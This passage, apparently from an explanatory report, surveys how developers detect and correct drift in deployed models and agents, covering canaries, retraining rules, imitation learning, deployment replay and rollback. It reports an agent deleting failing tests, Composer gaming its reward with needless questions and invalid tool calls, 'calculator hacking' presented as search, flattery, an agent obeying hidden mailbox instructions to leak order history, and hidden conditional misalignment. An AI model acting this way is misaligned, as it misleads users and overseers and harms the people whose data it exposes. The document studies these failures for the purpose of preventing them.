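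At the low cost, removing the canary from the framework raised utility on 11 of the 13 streams and lowered it on one. This also removed rollback, which can happen only during a canary. The canary had rejected many new models that would have been improvements. It also delayed the ones it accepted, and in the first stage of each trial the old, drifted model still handled 80% of the traffic. A canary protects users from a bad new model but keeps them on the current one longer, which is a bad tradeoff if the current one has already failed.

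These results are a good reason to skip the canary when a predictor is cheap and can be retrained every day, but they are much weaker evidence about chatbots. A major update to a language model costs far more than one bad reply, and Sadeghian and colleagues concede that they set their main range of costs too low. Their score also weights every error equally, whereas a canary for a chatbot exists largely to prevent rare, serious failures. Still, the canary didn't reliably prevent the worst slumps in accuracy. Adding one to the policy that retrains at every alarm reduced the deepest slump on only six of the 13 streams.

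A canary as small as this one would miss rare failures anyway, since measuring them takes thousands of replies. A larger canary doesn't help either if it measures the wrong thing. HH passed OpenAI's A/B test, which was in effect a canary release.

The best settings varied between streams too. Sending 10% of traffic to the new model instead of 20% raised utility by about 12,400 on one stream and lowered it by about 2,900 on another. Of 21 changes to the settings, 10 helped on one group of streams and hurt on another. Anyone adopting the framework would have to tune it on their own data.

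### Matching the response to the cause

Retraining is the wrong response to some kinds of drift. Suppose a lender's data feed breaks and starts to report incomes in cents instead of dollars. The loan model's errors rise, and an automatic system retrains it on the new data. The retrained model learns to treat incomes as cents. When an engineer repairs the feed, every applicant appears to earn a hundredth of their actual income, and the model's errors rise again. Repairing the feed without retraining the model would have fixed the original problem.

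Sadeghian and colleagues built a stream to demonstrate this danger, with corruption subtle enough to get past the automatic checks on incoming data. The framework rolled back as planned but still made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than the policy that retrained at every alarm. The researchers attribute similar losses on a related stream to the framework training its new models on about 30% fewer labelled examples, and to the learning algorithm's poor handling of a column of flight numbers.

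The design of the stream may be a third cause, because the corruption never ended and a model that had learned from garbled inputs kept receiving them. In the lender's case, most of the damage comes after the repair. Retraining on corrupted data is therefore most harmful when the fault is temporary, which this experiment didn't test.

A different experiment did include a temporary fault, followed soon after by real drift. A system that could retrain as soon as the inputs were clean reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for one that had to wait a fixed 5,000 predictions. Sadeghian and colleagues designed the data stream for this experiment after an earlier stream had shown no difference, so the result shows only that retraining once inputs are clean, instead of after a fixed wait, can help.

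For a chatbot, the corrupted data can be user feedback. If OpenAI had responded to the complaints by retraining on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from HH's conversations, it would have used the same signal that helped cause the problem.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured how much the right diagnosis is worth. The method compares an older window of data with a recent one by training two classifiers to guess which window an example came from. The first sees only the input, and the second also sees the right answer. If the first can tell the windows apart, the inputs have changed. If the second does better than the first, the link between inputs and answers has changed as well. In symbols,

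I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

where Z is the window, X the input and Y the right answer, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term on the right corresponds to covariate drift and the second to concept drift. If the first classifier is almost always right, the two windows have so little in common that nobody can tell whether the link has changed, and the method asks for more data.

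Oda then compared never retraining with retraining after every alarm, at a cost of 2,000 labels each time, on three artificial streams.

| Stream | What changed | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | The rule for the right answer | 60.4% | 86.2% |
| SEA | A threshold in the rule | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| Covariate | Only the inputs | 89.4% | 89.6% |

Retraining gained 25.8 percentage points on the first stream and 0.2 on the last. Retraining only when the monitor diagnosed concept drift matched the gains on the first two streams and used no labels on the third. The monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, but its true error rate could still be up to about 9%. It needs labels to recognise concept drift, so the diagnosis came 2,000 examples late when the labels did.

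Oda recommends leaving a deployed model alone when only the inputs have changed, but that works only if the model handles the new inputs well. The shop assistant that was always bad at Portuguese would still need training in that language.

Oda's monitor also looks only at the data and never at the model's replies. If an update makes a chatbot flatter its users, the questions and the right answers stay the same, and the monitor has nothing to report. A developer who suspects policy drift has to compare the system with its baseline as well. Put together, the evidence points to different responses:

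| What changed | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Replies to the same prompts differ from the baseline | Patch the prompt or roll back, then find the cause |
| The right answers | Errors rise on familiar kinds of input | Retrain, or give the model the new information |
| The mix of inputs | Inputs differ, but accuracy on each kind is steady | Leave the model alone unless it handles the new inputs badly |
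| The quality of the data | Missing values, wrong units or frozen readings | Repair the feed and don't retrain until it is clean |

### Retraining only when drift is measured

Even when retraining is the right response, it may not be worth the cost. One of the policies that Sadeghian and colleagues used for comparison retrains only if

accuracy lost × predictions until the next drift ≥ cost of retraining

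If accuracy has dropped by 5 percentage points and 10,000 predictions remain, retraining could prevent up to 500 errors, so it is worth doing if the penalty for retraining is less than 500 errors. When the penalty was ten errors or fewer, this simple rule beat the full framework on 10 of the 13 streams. Its weakness is its reliance on a guess about when the next drift will come. With a penalty of 1,000 errors, it almost stopped retraining on the forest-cover stream, and its accuracy fell to 42.5%.

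Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied the same choice with 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict defaults, then tested several maintenance policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. One policy retrained the model every year on the previous three years of loans. Another acted only when the data had changed by more than a threshold. After moderate drift, if the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate, it recalibrated the model, adjusting those probabilities without changing how the model ranked borrowers. After severe drift, it retrained the model.

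| Policy | AUC | Year-to-year volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act only on measured drift | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

The AUC here is the probability that the model rates a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. Volatility is the average yearly change in the AUC plus the average yearly change in the calibration error, which is the gap between predicted and actual default rates. The drift-triggered policy achieved about 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at 27% of the cost. It retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. The study sets the cost of a retraining at 5 and a recalibration at 1, which gives a total of 7, so the reported cost of 12 may include the initial training.

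The claim that the drift-triggered policy was also more stable is weaker. Yearly retraining did better on a measure that counts only changes for the worse (0.014 compared with 0.017), and the confidence intervals for the two policies overlap almost completely, as expected with only nine years of data. Recalibrating every year reduced the average calibration error but made the model less stable than leaving it alone, perhaps because each adjustment partly fitted a single year's noise.

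Rahman and Tabassum assume that a lender knows each year's defaults in time to correct the model for the next, but many borrowers default later than that. They also chose the drift thresholds by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years that they used to compare the policies. A lender in 2010 would have had to set the thresholds without knowing how much drift would occur over the next nine years.

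## Why corrections built from logs can fail in use

Most retraining relies on logs, which cover only the situations that earlier policies reached. A corrected model acts differently, so it reaches other situations, and its developer may have no record of what it does there. Suppose a company's coding agent has started to delete failing tests instead of fixing the code, and the company retrains it on logs of expert programmers. The experts rarely break anything, so the retrained agent's first mistake leaves it with a half-broken program unlike any in their logs. Rolling back to an earlier version carries less of this risk, because that version has already served real users.

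### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for models that learn to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the model picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert's logs cover. The worst case works as follows:

1. At each step, a model that has made no mistake so far makes its first one with probability ε.
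2. The mistake takes the model somewhere unfamiliar, where it may get every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on.
3. The expected cost is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly T²ε/2.

The general bound is T²ε wrong steps, because ε is an average over the steps and the errors may all fall on the first one. For T = 50 and ε = 0.01, that is 25 wrong steps out of 50. If the errors fall evenly across the steps, the worst case is about 11.

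A model that errs 1% of the time in the situations its own actions lead to does far better, averaging Tε = 0.5 mistakes per run. If a mistake has later consequences, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs ten steps to repair an error, the bound is 5. Deleting the only copy of a database could ruin the whole run, which would bring the bound back to 25.

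*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), a way to get the lower figure. DAgger first trains a model on the expert's runs. It then lets the model act, records the situations the model gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds the answers to all the earlier data, retrains the model, and repeats the process.

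One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. Training on more laps by a human expert did not help, because the laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after 15. In a Super Mario game, a model trained only on expert play kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its logs contained no examples of getting unstuck.

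DAgger helped much less when a model read handwritten words letter by letter, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The model's guess at one letter was only a small part of what it used to read the next. Compounding errors matter most when a model's actions largely determine what it sees next, as they do for an agent that edits files for an hour.

For a deployed agent, reviewers could act as the expert by going through failed runs and writing down what the agent should have done at each point. This is expensive, and the number of rounds required in theory grows roughly in proportion to T. The early rounds also require letting a flawed model act. Its mistakes are harmless in a racing game, but a company would have to use a test environment or expose its customers to them.

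### When expert logs are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that training on expert logs can work much better than the T²ε bound suggests. That bound takes the error rate per step as given. They look instead at the probability that a run departs from the expert's choices at any point, and show that

extra cost ≤ highest possible cost of a run × probability of at least one departure

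A model that errs independently in 1% of steps departs from the expert in about 40% of 50-step runs, so the extra cost could be as high as 20. A model that departs in only 1% of runs costs at most 0.5, the same as in the favourable case above. Longer runs don't necessarily require more expert runs to reach that level, provided that:

- training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability and is already standard for language models;
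- the model is capable of representing the expert's policy exactly;
- the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do;
- the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better across the board.

Some of the conditions are easier to meet when the "expert" is the approved version of the same model. The two versions share an architecture, so the drifted one can in principle represent the approved one exactly, which it may not be able to do for a human expert. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert acts at random, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of their length, even if the expert is available throughout training. The growth is slower if no single action matters much. Errors can also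 compound when the model can't represent the expert.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. Longer runs made no real difference to how well a model imitated a simulated walker or an Atari player. But in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences made imitation worse, apparently because the expert's policy became more complex. Foster and colleagues still expect consulting an expert to help in practice. For example, an expert's first move may be very hard to copy, while a mistake in it is easy to correct on the second move.

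These results are about logs of an expert. A drifted model's logs are much less useful for building a correction, because they mainly record what the corrected model should stop doing.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

Developers can also use logs to estimate how well a new policy would perform, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. The standard method gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

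weight of a run = product over all steps of π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

The weighted average of the logged results is then correct on average but can be extremely noisy. If the new policy makes each action in a 50-step run 1.1 times as likely, the run's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Among 1,000 runs whose other weights are close to 1, that run would supply about a tenth of the estimate.

Most runs contain some actions that are more likely under the new policy and some that are less likely, so the ratios partly cancel. How much this helps depends on how far the policy has changed. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 50 steps, and the old policy picked each of them half the time. The table gives a standard approximation of how many logged runs carry as much information as one run of the new policy.

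| How often the new policy picks the first action | Logged runs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 7 |
| 70% | 1,700 |
| 80% | 4.7 million |

A developer can therefore use logs to evaluate a slight adjustment, but the method becomes unreliable for the larger corrections that serious drift requires. The problem is worse for language models, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the corrected model assigns each token 1.01 times the probability that the logged model did, a 500-token reply gets a weight of about 145.

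Capping the weights reduces the noise but biases the estimate. Weighting can't help if the old policy never took the action in question. If a drifted agent never asked for permission before sending an email, its logs contain nothing about how people would respond if it asked.

Another approach is to return to a logged decision and try a different action. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) restore an agent's tools to their state at a saved point in a run. They carry out both the agent's original action and an alternative, and let a frozen copy of the agent finish each run. The difference between the final scores estimates how much the decision mattered.

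The estimate is only as good as the match between the frozen copy and the current agent. Suppose that at every step the two policies' probabilities for any set of actions differ by at most ε, and that L decisions remain. With scores between 0 and 1, Meng and colleagues prove that

error in the expected score ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^L

The two policies can be made to agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they make the same choices to the end with probability at least (1 − ε)^L. The probability that they differ at some step is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L. With ε = 0.02, this bound is about 0.64 for L = 50, which rules out very little, and about 0.10 when five decisions are left. These are worst cases, and Meng and colleagues keep ε small by replacing the frozen copy after every batch of training.

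Replaying every decision would take too many resources, so the method replays a random sample and scales up the results. If a decision has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, its correction is multiplied by 20, and a few such corrections can dominate a batch. The method also needs tools that can return exactly to an earlier state, so live services and irreversible actions have to be replaced with safe simulations.

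### Replaying logged conversations before a release

OpenAI uses a simpler kind of replay to test new models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team uses the resulting rates as forecasts and checks them against real traffic after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

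OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

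But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. It came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better in the categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11. Those categories matter most to someone looking for drift, though 11 is a small sample.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

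Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the real service. To measure how much using old conversations mattered, they ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. The results differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Logs from the earlier model are therefore a reasonable guide to the later one's behavior, at least for a single reply and between two fairly similar models.

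Replay also reduces the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests.

Replaying logged conversations through a new model cannot show how users would have responded to it. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and start a soggy cereal cafe. The old model advised caution, and the user wrote back, "Fair point." If the new model calls the idea brilliant, the user's logged reply no longer fits, and nobody knows what the user would have said or done. Replay can start from a later point in the conversation, but the old model's replies will have shaped the conversation up to then. A model that gradually draws users into a delusion could therefore look harmless when its replies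 are tested one at a time.

A developer can have another model play the user, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their study of delusional conversations, but a simulated user may not react as a real one would. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This suggests that most of the misbehaviour they track doesn't take several turns to develop, but sycophancy may.

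Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools of coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model also had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

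### When each new model changes the data for the next

A new model may also change how people behave, and so change the data for its successor. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default.

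A small calculation, based on their similar coin-flip example, shows what retraining does in this case. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank's predictions had no effect. For each percentage point the predicted rate is above 50%, the higher interest adds a quarter of a point to the true rate. A model that predicts 70% therefore produces a default rate of 75%. Retrained on the new data, it predicts 75%, which produces 76.25%. With repeated retraining, the default rate settles at about 76.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

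The model is now "performatively stable", meaning retraining no longer changes it. Before that, a drift detector could report concept drift after every release, even though the bank itself was causing the drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) covers how to detect this kind of drift.

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. If μ is the group's excess over 50% without any feedback and s is the strength of the feedback, then

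stable excess = μ / (1 − s)

most accurate excess = μ / (1 − 2s)

With μ = 0.2 and s = 0.25, the model with the lowest average squared error predicts a default rate of 90%, which produces a true rate of 80%. It has the lowest error despite predicting ten points too high because its prediction pushes more borrowers into default, and outcomes are easier to predict when most borrowers have the same one. Neither model is good for the borrowers. A developer who judges retraining only by prediction error could favor a model for making its own predictions come true.

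Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data change only mildly in response to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with one lowest point). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle, and large neural networks generally don't meet the condition on the loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. It also proves that a broad class of learning algorithms can still reach a form of stability, however the data respond to the model.

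Language models can directly affect the training data of later models, because their output ends up in it. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), repeated training on generated text can make a model lose some of the variety in the original data, which researchers call model collapse. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction* (not the 2020 paper with a similar title) describes a proof that this kind of retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

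An update can also change which users give feedback. If it makes a chatbot more flattering, some people who dislike flattery will leave. The next ratings will come from those who stayed, and a model trained on those ratings may flatter even more. The logs would contain little sign of a problem, since the remaining users are satisfied.

### Training on fixed comparisons or fresh replies

Developers often train language models on human preferences, using pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. In offline training, the model learns directly from a fixed set of such pairs. In online training, it keeps writing new replies, and a second model trained on the same pairs judges them. "Online" here refers to where the training data come from, and both methods are still offline interventions.

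*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared online and offline training on four public datasets covering summarisation, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. Online training generally gave better replies for the same amount of change to the model, and its best results were better on all four datasets. With both methods, quality rose at first and then fell as training went on, because the model was learning to produce replies that an imperfect judge preferred.

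They tested whether more varied data, better replies in the fixed dataset, a different loss function or a larger model could explain the gap, and none did. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two replies people preferred, but worse at writing good ones. Offline training did improve when it used replies close to those the model itself would write at the start. This fits the compounding argument, since a model benefits most from correction on the kind of output it produces.

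The models in that study were not state of the art even in 2024. More recent results support the same conclusion but don't isolate the cause. Meng and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000 demonstrations. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, it gave a correct answer with complete evidence 43.3% of the time. Further training on its own attempts raised this to between 48.5% and 56.7%, depending on the method. This stage also added rewards and a lot of computation, so on-policy data (data produced by the version of the model being trained) may explain only part of the gain.

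### Retraining every few hours on real use

One solution to the problem of old logs is to retrain so often that the logs are always recent. The company that makes Cursor did this first with a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the model learned from which suggestions users accepted, using data from over 400 million requests a day. By March 2026 the company was using a similar method to retrain Composer on a five-hour cycle.

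The short cycle keeps the training data almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Real use also provides users' responses to the new model, which replay lacks. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error.

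This method relies only on a reward calculated from users' behaviour, whereas DAgger has an expert to say what the model should have done. Composer learned to exploit the reward by responding with needless questions instead of risky edits, and by making invalid tool calls on difficult tasks. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so the model avoided a bad score by making them.

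Suppose a model scores +1 for success and −1 for failure, and succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call never enters the training data, so it counts as 0, which is better than the average for an honest attempt. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Filtering logs before training can create the same incentive if the model's actions affect which examples are removed.

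Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who want to get work done will notice. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but much less convincing for behaviour users like, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Real users provide better evidence of what they like than any simulation, but the intended policy may require responses they don't like.

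Frequent releases also make slow drift harder to see. In the earlier monitoring example, an alarm took 25 days. A developer releasing a new version every five hours could produce 120 versions in that time. If each one lowered the share of good replies by 0.1 percentage points, the total loss would be 12 points, but comparing each version only with the one before it would probably miss the decline. Developers also need to compare new versions with a fixed baseline from well before the latest update.

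The method may become less effective as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone checks the result. If a task takes a day, developers on a five-hour cycle would replace the model four times before the user responded. They would then have to release models less often or train each new model on the actions of an older one.

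## What a late intervention cannot undo

A prompt patch, a rollback or retraining changes what a system does next. None of them can recall an email a drifted agent has already sent, and they may come too late to keep the drifted model's outputs out of its successor's training data.

### Actions in the world

A developer can delete the last ten steps from an agent's message history and restart the agent from there, but any email it sent in those steps stays sent. El Hamraoui and colleagues therefore classify an agent's drift by what it did after the onset and, if it only read things, by whether the cause is still there:

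- The agent only read things, and the cause has passed, as with a chance misstep. Restarting it from before the onset is enough.
- The agent only read things, but the cause remains, such as a message with hidden instructions that is still in the mailbox. The restarted agent will meet the same message, so it also needs a warning.
- The agent wrote something, for example by sending money or deleting a file. Someone has to repair the damage as well as restart the agent.

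In classical planning theory, *POLAR* (2026) notes, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. El Hamraoui and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a write is irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that restores the earlier state using only the information it has. For example, an agent that can freely change a phone number in a customer database can restore the old number only if it still has a record of it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible when undoing it would take too many resources.

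The recovery system is a small language model that audits the main agent's run as follows:

1. Start at the step where an outside detector suspects that drift began.
2. Judge whether that step fits the task.
3. If it doesn't, list the writes that succeeded, look up the documentation of the applications involved, and sort the writes into reversible and irreversible.
4. Move back one step and repeat, until several steps in a row fit the task. A single step isn't enough, because a drifted agent may briefly return to its task.
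5. If the drifted steps contain only reads, restart the main agent from just before the earliest of them. If they contain a write, send a report to a human.

El Hamraoui and colleagues' system currently calls a human for any write. They eventually want it to undo reversible writes itself and call a human only for irreversible ones.

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a customer's parcel is late. At step 1 the agent opens the customer's record, which includes a phone number, and at step 2 it looks up the parcel. At step 3 it checks the mailbox for news from the courier and reads a message containing an attacker's hidden instructions. It follows them, replacing the customer's phone number with the attacker's at step 4 and emailing the customer's order history to the attacker at step 5.

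A detector flags step 5. The recovery model classifies that step as drifted and marks the email as irreversible, because the agent has no way to recall it. It marks the new phone number at step 4 as reversible, because the old one still appears in the agent's history from step 1. Steps 3 and 2 fit the task. If the system requires two such steps in a row before it stops, it stops at step 2 and marks step 4 as the start of the drift. A human then restores the number, warns the customer, and deletes the message so that the restarted agent can't read it again, but the attacker still has the order history.

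The experiments are much narrower than this example. El Hamraoui and colleagues used 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated applications, and caused drift by inserting an instruction to do a different, read-only task. Without recovery, the agents completed none of their original tasks. The table shows the share of task goals the agents completed when either a trained 2-billion-parameter model or the large model running the task handled recovery.

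| Cause of drift and main agent | No drift | Recovery by small model | Recovery by large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing cause, GPT-4o | 35.3% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Persisting cause, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Persisting cause, GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Restarting clearly helps when an agent has only read things. The smaller differences mean little, since GPT-4o's score without any drift varied between the two experiments, from 35.3% to 42.5%. The weaker GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning it received after a restart.

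El Hamraoui and colleagues did not test undoing a write. They had another model grade how well the recovery model sorted writes into reversible and irreversible, and training raised that grade only from 0.72 to 0.78 out of 1. They worry that the recovery model may invent an undo function that the application doesn't have. They also assume that every step after the onset has drifted, although real drift can come and go.

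Another weakness of the published procedure is that it starts at the suspected onset and only moves backwards. If the detector in the example had correctly named step 4, the recovery model would not have examined the email at step 5. And if step 4 had been a harmless read, the system would have restarted the agent without telling anyone about the email. A safer version would also check every step from the suspected onset to the end of the run.

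Developers can sometimes compensate for an action they cannot undo. Database engineers use the saga pattern, which splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with an action that makes up for it, such as a refund for a payment. If the job fails, the system runs these compensating actions in reverse order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the pattern to agents. It sorts actions into those a developer can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. It also warns that when several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

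Compensation does little to reverse a leak of information. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a local file does not prove that a disclosure has been undone, because other people may have copies.

Restarting an agent can even cause new damage. An agent that has lost its memory of making a payment may make it again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists such duplicates among the known failures of long-running agents. It recommends linking every outside action to the stored records that justified it, so that when a record turns out to be wrong, the developer has a list of actions to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

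### Later models and released weights

Drift can also outlive the model in which it began. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

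The increase didn't look alarming at the time. Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI's analysis led to the cause. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including one called "Nerdy". Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

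The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

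Reusing the model's outputs probably spread the habit further. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the playful replies mentioned goblins. When such replies became examples for fine-tuning, the model learned to produce more of them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

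OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to stop it from mentioning the creatures.

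OpenAI's account doesn't give absolute rates, so goblins may still have been rare after a 175% rise. It also doesn't separate the spread caused by reused outputs from the spread caused directly by the reward. But the next model still showed the drift after OpenAI withdrew the setting that had caused it.

Goblins are also unusually easy to filter because developers can search for the word, whereas no keyword identifies flattery or subtly bad advice. A developer who records which model version wrote each training example could at least remove everything a drifted version produced.

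Developers can't roll back a model once they have released its weights for anyone to download. They can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but they can't delete other people's copies or the models fine-tuned from them. They may not even know which versions are in use, because hosts don't always serve the published weights, as the audit of Llama endpoints showed. By contrast, a developer who offers a model only through its own API can replace it for every customer. One advantage of released weights is that anyone can keep the original file as a permanent baseline.

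### Repairs that pass the usual tests

In Kaplan's experiments, training on harmful medical advice changed a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Reversing it can take little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on correct examples. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous reply. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

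The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original level. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good data may therefore stop a fault from spreading without removing it. Wang and colleagues claim an easy repair only for this type of misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that misbehaviour can remain even after training on far more good data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat replies. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But when a system prompt told it to write its answers as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the original coding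 tasks, the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt.

With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three trained copies of the model, 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the team also found leftover misbehaviour in DeepSeek-V3.1 and when they used a different set of good data.

Much more misbehaviour stayed hidden when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when the coding prompt was added. Developers are more likely to encounter this case by accident, because a drifted model's outputs usually enter a training set alongside plenty of good data.

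The two teams' results are compatible because Wang and colleagues' main test did not use prompts that resembled the bad data. A developer who has repaired a model should test it with such prompts, but this requires knowing which data caused the drift. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 0.41% also takes about 730 clean replies to these prompts.

A repair may also fail to carry over from one task to another. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks, the models with the safe teacher did considerably worse at imitating it. The paper concludes that more safety training on a subset of tasks may not be enough.

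A repair made on agent tasks can survive a later update. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scored agents separately on safety and helpfulness, using 144 tasks with simulated tools. Later training for helpfulness was expected to undo most of the agents' safety training, but 84% of the safety gains remained. A developer still has to test whether a repair extends to tasks outside the training set.

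### Drift within one conversation

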